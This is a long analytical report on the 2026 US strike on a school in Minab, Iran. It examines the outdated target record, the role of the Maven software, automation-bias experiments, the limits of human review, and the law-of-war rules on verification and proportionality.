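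Staff officers used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The officials said the administration's order left less time to finalise the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours, and that the resulting urgency contributed to the error.

Public accounts disagree about what the software did at this stage. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and considers the technology far from making targeting decisions. None of these accounts establishes which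 part of Maven proposed the Minab site. Given what the record contained, any method that ranked IRGC naval facilities highly would have proposed it.

The site then went through the rest of the approval process. Former officers told Albergotti that in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people would normally also check that the targets were legitimate. A lawyer who read "IRGC naval facility" in the file could correctly advise that such a place was a lawful target. More reviewers add little protection when they all work from the same record, for the same reason that headquarters sharing a picture can share its mistakes.

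### Optional vetting

Vetting is meant to test the record itself. Under the joint doctrine that Bloomberg saw, it is optional, and a commander may order it once the command has assembled its target list. Reviewers would examine new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. Either could have exposed the error at Minab, but finding the 2019 remark would have meant searching a tool that MIDB could not access.

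A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a planned campaign would be "unthinkable". CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether the command used the formal vetting process. Either that process failed to catch a school that was visible from space, or planners skipped the step most likely to reveal that a record was old.

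According to CNN's sources, as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and this led directly to the strike. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Both accounts can be right, because a commander may know that many files are old without knowing that one of them describes a school. But the general warning would have been reason enough to order new images of every target on the first-day list.

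Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. The Pentagon had long understood the danger. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a manual's warning that careless target development could have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

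The rush is harder to defend here than in the air defence cases. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, made this distinction in remarks quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. She argued that forces under attack may have no time to plan, but that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when the attacker chooses when to begin.

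### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

A team that specialised in preventing civilian harm might also have reviewed the site. The Biden administration built up such teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Because they do not depend on the target record alone, they had a better chance than most reviewers of noticing that it was wrong.

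Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. In an April letter, senators gave the same figures for CENTCOM and wrote that Hegseth had reportedly overruled top military leaders to make the cuts (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also wrote that he had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist, reports a smaller cut at CENTCOM, to a third of its earlier staffing. The two counts may cover different groups of staff.

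No one on the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The investigators attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine.

The remaining specialist could not have reviewed all 1,000 targets alone. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 167 hours, or roughly 21 eight-hour days. Ten people could have finished in just over two days. Bloomberg's account leaves open whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A person assigned to map the civilian surroundings would probably have found a school with its own website, but a hurried check based on the old imagery could have missed it.

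### How many people died

Reported death tolls differ. In March, Iranian authorities gave a toll of 168, which Amnesty could not corroborate because it had no access to the country. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported Iran's claim of more than 150 dead, which AFP could not verify. On 9 April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total to 156. Airwars (2026) compared the prosecutor's list with independent reports and kept adding names until October.

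| Source | Date | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, cited by Amnesty International | March 2026 | 168 | At least 110 |
| The Economist, relayed by Hvylya | March 2026 | 175 | Most of the dead |
| Minab prosecutor, cited by Airwars | 9 April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | June 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |
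| Airwars | 8 October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars's figure has the best support because it rests on 157 named people. All the children Airwars identified were 13 or younger. The prosecutor's count of 156 includes the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, along with 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door. Bloomberg did not explain its total of nearly 200 in its June article and gave a lower total in a later one.

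The counts of children agree more closely than the totals, but the Iranian statement of "at least 110" listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120.

Many children were in the building because the war started on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers were calling parents to collect their children, but many families had not yet arrived. The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at 10:45, while an injured teacher remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

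### The dispute over the role of AI

No public evidence shows that a recogniser mislabelled the building. As far as anyone outside the investigation can tell, the error was an outdated database record. People had entered the label when it was probably true, and the false label was in the database before Maven received it. The dispute is about whether AI made the wrong record more likely to lead to a strike.

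In an article published in March, Albergotti argues against blaming AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the fault lay with the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists. He argues that AI was unlikely to have made this error because software can process far more material than human analysts can. He also argues that a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented the strike.

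Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge. He told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. Bloomberg later reported that the school was itself a listed target, which contradicts that part of his explanation.

The claim that AI might have caught the error is reasonable but untested. Albergotti's sources said the military has computer-vision software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. But reviewers commonly send it only the targets where they have already noticed an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Used this way, the software cannot catch a change, such as a new wall, at a site where reviewers noticed nothing odd.

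Bloomberg's September article added evidence that Albergotti did not have. Officials involved in the investigation said some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The personnel expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but the officials did not know why they had this expectation. Such overreliance is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

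Expecting Maven to check for old records changes how people read a screen with no warnings. If the software does not make that check, the lack of a warning is no evidence of whether a record is current. An officer who believed that Maven was checking would have had less reason to order new images than an officer with no software.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

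Palantir's denial and the investigators' account could both be true, because Maven may have worked exactly as the contract specified while its users thought it was doing more. It is unclear who gave them that idea. Palantir employs several former senior officers, some with high-level clearances inside CENTCOM's headquarters, but their reported role is to keep the software running, and no published account suggests that they misled anyone.

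Some coverage goes well beyond the evidence. NDTV writes that the Pentagon knows its overreliance on AI was behind the tragedy, but the officials named it as only one of several causes, along with old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is more careful, noting that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided on the attack. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

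On the present evidence, the database error came first and would have been dangerous even without AI. Maven probably contributed by letting staff prepare a very long target list very quickly, and by giving some of them false confidence in it. How much this mattered depends on what CENTCOM would have done without the software. A slower process might have produced a shorter list and left time for new imagery, but the analysts who reviewed the building after 2019 were not under that time pressure and still left the record unchanged.

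### Checks added to Maven after the strike

Palantir has since given Maven some of the functions that CENTCOM staff thought it already had. According to one unnamed person familiar with the work, the new tools recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the tools had already caught some anomalies. The number of anomalies and the number of false alarms are not public.

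Targeting experts have suggested a related check that would compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June.

These checks can be useful without being very precise, because a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, whereas one from a recogniser can put a civilian on a target list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and a check flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Only 15 percent of the roughly 59 alerts would be real, but at ten minutes each, a person could review them all in about ten hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole list.

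One wrong record in the example still gets through. Comparing the target file with public maps would not help where the maps are poor or as old as the file. The tools also need access to analysts' notes in other systems. If Maven cannot search those systems, another note like the one from 2019 could go unread.

### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the September Los Angeles Times article. By early March, a preliminary review had also found that the United States was likely responsible. In public, President Trump suggested on 9 March that "Iran or somebody else" had done it, and he told Fox News on 14 July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. By June, the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base, according to Airwars.

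Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, ordered the full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. CNN's sources said the command then let only a few officers see them, although the findings could have helped others who were still choosing targets in Iran.

The military also held back the third stage of its battle damage assessment, a separate review that would normally follow such a strike. The first two stages, which establish whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target, took place within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered that stage. One of CNN's sources said it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a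 DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined the president's account of them.

Pressure from Congress grew over the summer. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July that lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release the findings of a probe into the strike. Later that month, Senator Tim Kaine asked in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) why the school had stayed on the target list for years and what formal procedure analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

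In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. For months, officials have described the investigation as all but complete, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon's official position is that it is still going on. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

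No news of a release had appeared by 3 December 2026. The Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* is about a different event, an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March.

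## Why human reviewers let wrong labels through

Several people could have stopped the strike on the Minab school, but none did. In many of the earlier cases, an operator, an analyst or a commander also accepted a false label they could have rejected. One reason is that the label itself changes how people carry out the review.

### How a label changes the review

An analyst who sees a farmer's white pickup on unmarked video has to work out who is driving it. If the pickup instead appears as a red symbol marked "hostile", the analyst looks for a reason to remove the label. The analyst will rarely find one in a brief check, because an armed group's pickup looks much the same from the air.

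Reviewers see only the objects that software or colleagues have already marked as targets, and most of those labels may be correct. If 95 percent are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 percent of the time and gets little practice at recognising wrong labels.

The confidence score attached to a label can also affect how long reviewers spend checking it. Busy staff have reason to focus on cases that look doubtful, so a crop sprayer labelled "launcher" with 97.6 percent confidence may get less attention than a real launcher at 60 percent. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves parts of judgment from people into the system. Ideally, this gives people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful, but they also see less of the detail that would reveal a mistake.

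### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong output, as the Patriot operator did when he approved the attack on the F/A-18. It can also make them do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag stale records may have made this second kind of error, which is harder to study because it leaves no bad recommendation to examine.

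Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as support. It can occur without a machine, and the Vincennes crew member who kept reporting that the airliner was descending while it climbed may be an example.

A crew that expects a bomber may grow more confident after seeing behavior that isn't evidence either way. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a driver is a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 4. The driver then loads containers, picks up a passenger and stops at a building. If an innocent driver is just as likely to do each of these things, the odds should not change. But if the crew believes a bomber is twice as likely to do each one, it multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, to 8 to 4, and becomes 67 percent sure that the driver is a bomber.

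Telling reviewers how often a recogniser fails may reduce automation bias, but it will not help if their suspicion came from an informant rather than the recogniser.

### Reviewers who share a source

Suppose three reviewers check every target and each catches half of the false ones. If they work from independent evidence, an error has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting past all three. If they all consult the same record, they catch or miss the same errors, and 50 percent get through. On a list with 40 false targets, 20 would get through instead of 5.

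Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same record still leaves 20 false targets. If that reviewer instead had a separate source and caught half of those 20, 10 would remain. Commanders can easily overlook this difference because the form shows four signatures in both cases.

The same group of reviewers may be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another. Three people who each watch fresh video have three chances to notice that a recogniser has mistaken a bus for a launcher. They have only one chance to notice that a database wrongly describes a building if they all take the description from that database. The reviews at Minab seem to have had this weakness.

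### Time pressure

Faster software lets a commander either check each target for longer or attack more targets. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the change in scale with a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate, a new target arrives every 29 minutes, day and night, instead of about every three and a half days, so the same number of reviewers would have less than 1 percent as much time for each one.

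Haste can cancel the benefit of several independent reviewers. If it cuts the share of errors each reviewer catches from 50 to 20 percent, three hurried reviewers together miss 51 percent of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), about as many as one unhurried reviewer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list less cross-checking and pressure to cut the time for complex judgments among the risks of decision support systems. The brief reviews of Lavender's output that some sources described would be an extreme case of such haste.

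### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice when identifying military aircraft. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile.

Each person did five practice rounds and ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. A note described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Half of the recommendations were wrong by design, regardless of the note.

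In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI slightly, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge rely on it more appropriately.

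The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion less well than the rest. The 20, 25 and 16 percent figures count all changed answers, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. If a low rate of change shows distrust among beginners, the even lower rate among the most knowledgeable should show more distrust. Some separate evidence suggests that knowledge helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

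Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Time pressure may have contributed, but difficulty also depended on how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, or 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. Someone who can barely tell two aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of automation bias in trained analysts.

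### The same test with officer cadets

In a May 2025 study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured automation bias in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong but a careful person could have seen the right answer.

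| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. This difference remained after the analysis controlled for practice scores, age, sex, and background in and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft does not seem to explain it.

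However, the 8.3 percent understates how many wrong labels would get past a cadet, because it counts only cadets who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's mistake. If cadets began with a wrong answer 23 percent of the time, as they did in the practice rounds, about 31 percent of the AI's errors would have gotten past them. The same calculation gives about 66 percent for the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

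Two features of the design probably made the advice less influential than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas a reviewer usually sees the label first. The AI was also wrong half the time, and people may rely more on a tool that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

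The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the note described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched public hardly responded to the note. The "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one, so the note led cadets to give its advice unearned weight. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army whose testing claims are sound. But an overconfident recogniser with a reassuring test certificate could also lead reviewers to give its labels unearned weight.

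### Experiments with Israeli military personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting by building a replica of a military's decision support system and testing it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In an essay on the study, Shereshevsky writes that they found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The essay does not give the size of the difference in willingness.

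More detailed information about the target removed the difference between the two sources. The second experiment showed three points of source data for each scenario, according to a reader's summary of the paper posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a reviewer's attitudes can affect the result even when the evidence is the same.

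These findings are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine suggests, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Lower approval of AI-based strikes could mean that people rejected good and bad recommendations alike, and explanations that restore trust could lead people to approve more of both. To measure how well people catch mistakes, an experiment would need to give participants some false targets and count how many they rejected.

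### What these samples can show about trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended using a public sample partly because they saw no reason to expect trained personnel to do this task differently. The cadet study gives one, since the cadets scored much higher in practice than the public sample and followed wrong advice less than half as often. The public results show that advice and the way it is described can change people's answers, but they should not be used as error rates for an air defence crew or a targeting cell.

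The cadet results carry over better, although the cadets were volunteers (236 of the 529 invited) with little at stake beyond a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. They also note that standing procedures could direct staff to trust an algorithm more than they should. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had professional training, but it had taught them to trust the system.

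The Israeli sample is the most relevant because its participants were military personnel looking at strike decisions. But no lives are at stake in an experiment, and participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they would be late in a long shift. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that its pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions recommended more rigorous experiments with better control of confounding factors. In the aircraft experiments, each person also judged a single picture alone, so the results do not show how a group behaves when everyone relies on the same file.

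### Ignoring correct warnings

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. It may save civilians when a reviewer rejects a false "target" label, but it may get them killed when the reviewer rejects a correct warning that a building is a school.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, at 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These percentages probably overstate aversion. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number of easy rounds in which they had AI advice, and the advice was correct in roughly half of them, or 258. With 229 recorded rejections of correct advice, cadets would have turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Many of them had presumably already given the correct answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues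 acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

They also cite Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The official inquiry does not support this account, because Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft. But the crew did overlook correct data, which can be just as deadly as rejecting a correct label.

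### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People also misidentify targets when no machine has mislabelled them. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack.

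Intelligence reports had warned of a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. A US team followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. They saw him make several stops and load containers of water, which they took for explosives. The military first defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

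Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. His recommendations included measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's conclusions.

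The public findings do not blame recognition software. The team was wrong about who was driving the car and why. They had hours to watch, far longer than the Patriot crew or the reviewers described in accounts of Lavender, but once they believed that Ahmadi was an attacker, watching longer gave them more innocent actions to misread. If they had known who he was, a call to his employer would probably have helped more than another hour of footage.

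Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two mistakes that predate the current systems, the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Wrong labels would therefore still occur without AI in targeting.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Armed forces often answer concerns about AI by saying that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an attack before it happens. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An article in the legal journal *Justice* describes the same principle in the Israeli military, where only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but it lists automation bias as a challenge. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), the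 German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB write that the human should remain the "final and sole decision-maker".

Cooper's statement can be true even when a strike hits the wrong target. He made it 11 days after the Minab strike, and no published account suggests that software approved that attack. Knowing who made the decision does not show whether that person could have discovered the error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have received little policy scrutiny because of a flawed assumption about the human role.

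Human review can work very well. In the Air Force test described earlier, analysts who used the software's poor labels as leads were reportedly right far more often than the software alone. They could check the imagery themselves and reject labels that looked wrong. At Minab, reviewers who had only the outdated record had no comparable way to test it. This evidence suggests that human review is a useful safeguard under some conditions but is not sufficient by itself.

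According to Devitt (2022), a person can be morally responsible for a decision only if they understand the situation, are able to intervene and are free to make their own choice. Someone misinformed by others is not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. Devitt argues that a human who cannot question the AI's output is not well enough informed to be responsible, and warns that society may punish the operator anyway while the people who built and deployed the system escape blame.

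A reviewer can properly check a label only with enough time to open the evidence behind it and look for an innocent explanation. The time needed depends on the case. A person may recognise a bus in seconds, but finding out whether a building is still a barracks may require a new satellite image.

The reviewer also needs independent evidence that could contradict a wrong label. Recent imagery or a local business listing might do this, but another copy of the target file cannot. Better displays can help with recogniser errors. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a screen for a submarine crew on which the software cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A heat map shows that the boat's harpoon has raised the "military" score, so the crew can dismiss that clue. The map would not reveal an error in a database record, because it shows only how the software scored the image.

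Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse a target, even when commanders want more targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominated targets are false. A good reviewer catches 25 of them but also wrongly rejects 4 percent of the 950 real ones, or 38. Of the 63 rejections, 60 percent are mistakes. A commander who saw only that figure might overrule or replace the reviewer, even though the reviewer had removed half of the false targets.

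## What the law requires before a label is acted on

The law of war often supports a reviewer who refuses a doubtful target, though the refusal may frustrate a commander. Attackers must do what they reasonably can to identify what they are about to hit. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Rule | Articles | What an attacker must do | US position |
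|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives | Accepts it as binding |
| Doubt | 50, 52 | Treat a doubtful person as a civilian, and presume that a school or house has no military use | Rejects this wording but has had its own presumption since 2023 |
| Verification | 57 | Do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian | Accepts a duty to take feasible precautions |
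| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Accepts it as binding |
| Weapons review | 36 | Check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all uses | Reviews weapons under its own policy |

The Protocol defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's use as a headquarters in 2013 therefore does not by itself make it a lawful target in 2026.

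The rules on civilians do not protect friendly troops. A crew that mistakenly shoots down an allied jet may break its own country's military law, but it does not normally breach the rules in the table.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Kuwait. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The Protocol therefore did not bind either side in the 2026 war. It also does not cover wars between a state and an armed group, such as the US campaign against al-Shabaab.

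Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, fills most of this gap. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, found that distinction, verification and proportionality are customary rules in every kind of war. The duty to review weapons is less clearly a customary rule.

Even for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, it is unclear how far Article 36 covers targeting software. A recogniser built into a missile is part of a weapon. Software that only recommends targets to a person may count as a "method of warfare", but a government could argue that it is just an office tool. A single review at purchase would also miss changes in performance after engineers retrain the software or a unit uses it on new terrain.

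### The US presumption of civilian status

The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 update reversed this. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

This is a real change, but the new presumption may be easier to overcome than the Protocol's. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school has a military use must treat it as civilian. The manual's presumption ends once the available information points to a military objective, and the manual sets no percentage for how strong that information must be. At Minab, the target record described the building as a military facility. A planner with no other information could have thought that the record overcame the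 presumption, but would still have had a duty to take feasible steps to verify it.

Some parties to the Protocol have also limited the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

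### From a label to a lawful target

The label "pickup truck" on the farmer's vehicle has almost no legal weight, because pickups are ordinary civilian objects. The "hostile" identity on its track has more weight, but the commander still has to decide whether the truck is serving a military purpose or whether its driver is someone the force may attack.

The label "member of an armed group" may not settle whether someone is a lawful target either. The ICRC holds that only members with a continuous combat role are lawful targets at any time, so a clerk on the group's payroll remains a civilian. The United States takes a broader view of membership. A system like Lavender could correctly identify a man as working for Hamas without resolving his legal status.

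A confidence score alone can't resolve doubt, because it usually covers only the type of object and may be badly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated score for "rocket launcher" wouldn't show whether the launcher was a decoy in somebody's yard.

No treaty specifies how certain an attacker must be that a target is military. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was military, given the attacker's circumstances and the information available. Under that test, 90 percent certainty might be enough to fire at a launcher that is about to fire on a base, but the same certainty would be much harder to defend as grounds for striking a house that a drone can watch for another day.

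### Second sources and cancelled attacks

States generally read "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes a strict view, saying that even slight doubt should lead planners to ask for more information and, if necessary, more reconnaissance.

A second source is most useful when it is quick to get and could change the decision. Suppose planners have a building recorded as a barracks, but 5 percent of buildings with that record are now schools. A new satellite image would show a playground or similar features at 90 percent of schools and 1 percent of barracks. The probability that the building is a school would rise from 5 to 83 percent if the image showed such features, and fall to about 0.5 percent if it did not. With days to prepare and a satellite available, it is hard to argue that ordering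 this image was infeasible.

A copy of the same record would leave the probability at 5 percent, so asking for one would not be real verification. The law accepts that a crew with a missile apparently coming at it may have no time to get better evidence. It is less lenient when the attacker created the urgency by choosing to start a war on a particular morning with more than 1,000 targets.

Even after an attack is approved, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty applies to the pilot or drone operator as well as the headquarters, since the pilot or operator may be the first to see a child in the yard. They must act on what they see even if the target has a red symbol on the COP.

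### Proportionality after a false label

The proportionality rule works badly when a target's label is wrong, because planners weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that does not exist. They may also undercount the harm. If they believe that a building contains only troops, they expect no civilian deaths, and the attack appears proportionate.

In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, Orenstein (2026) puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. Even if one room had held a military office, planners who knew about the pupils could hardly have justified destroying the building. But a proportionality check based on the old record could not have shown that the pupils were there.

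Lawyers also disagree about how to treat harm to bystanders when the target label is right. One view in a 2026 exchange is that any harm the attacker foresees but does not want is "incidental", however many civilians die. Opinio Juris' *A Rejoinder to the Incidental Civilian Harm Debate Part II* (2026) argues that the distinction should not depend on what the attacker wants, and that the law of war crimes gives better guidance. The dispute matters for the reported Israeli limits of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. A fixed limit does not replace a judgment about the military value of killing a particular man, and killing him has no military value if he is not a fighter.

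### Comparison with human performance

The law sets no percentage of civilians that an army may attack by mistake. A commander who knows that 5 percent of past labels were wrong may still lawfully act on a label that appears sound after proper checks. A low error rate for the month does not make it lawful to attack a target that is probably civilian.

Supporters of military AI often prefer to compare the software with people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If analysts mislabel 8 percent of targets and software 5 percent, the software mislabels 30 fewer people or places on a list of 1,000. Refusing to use it would seem perverse, and the duty to take feasible precautions might even favour using it.

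Those who would judge each target separately reply that the Protocol refers to "an attack" and "the objectives to be attacked", not to averages. They have the better reading of the text. An army that used the more accurate software but skipped a ten-minute check would not have done everything feasible, even if its overall results were better than last year's.

The comparison also depends on the number of targets. A slow staff that nominates 100 targets with an 8 percent error rate makes 8 mistakes, while software that nominates 1,000 with a 5 percent error rate makes 50. The average error rate may also hide who is harmed. If most of the 50 are rescue workers whose phone records resemble those of militants, a commander who knows this has a specific reason to doubt every label based on such records.

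The two approaches are compatible if they are used for different decisions. Average performance is good evidence for choosing between tools. The decision to attack a particular building depends on the evidence about that building, including the tool's error rate.

### The UN mission's findings on Minab

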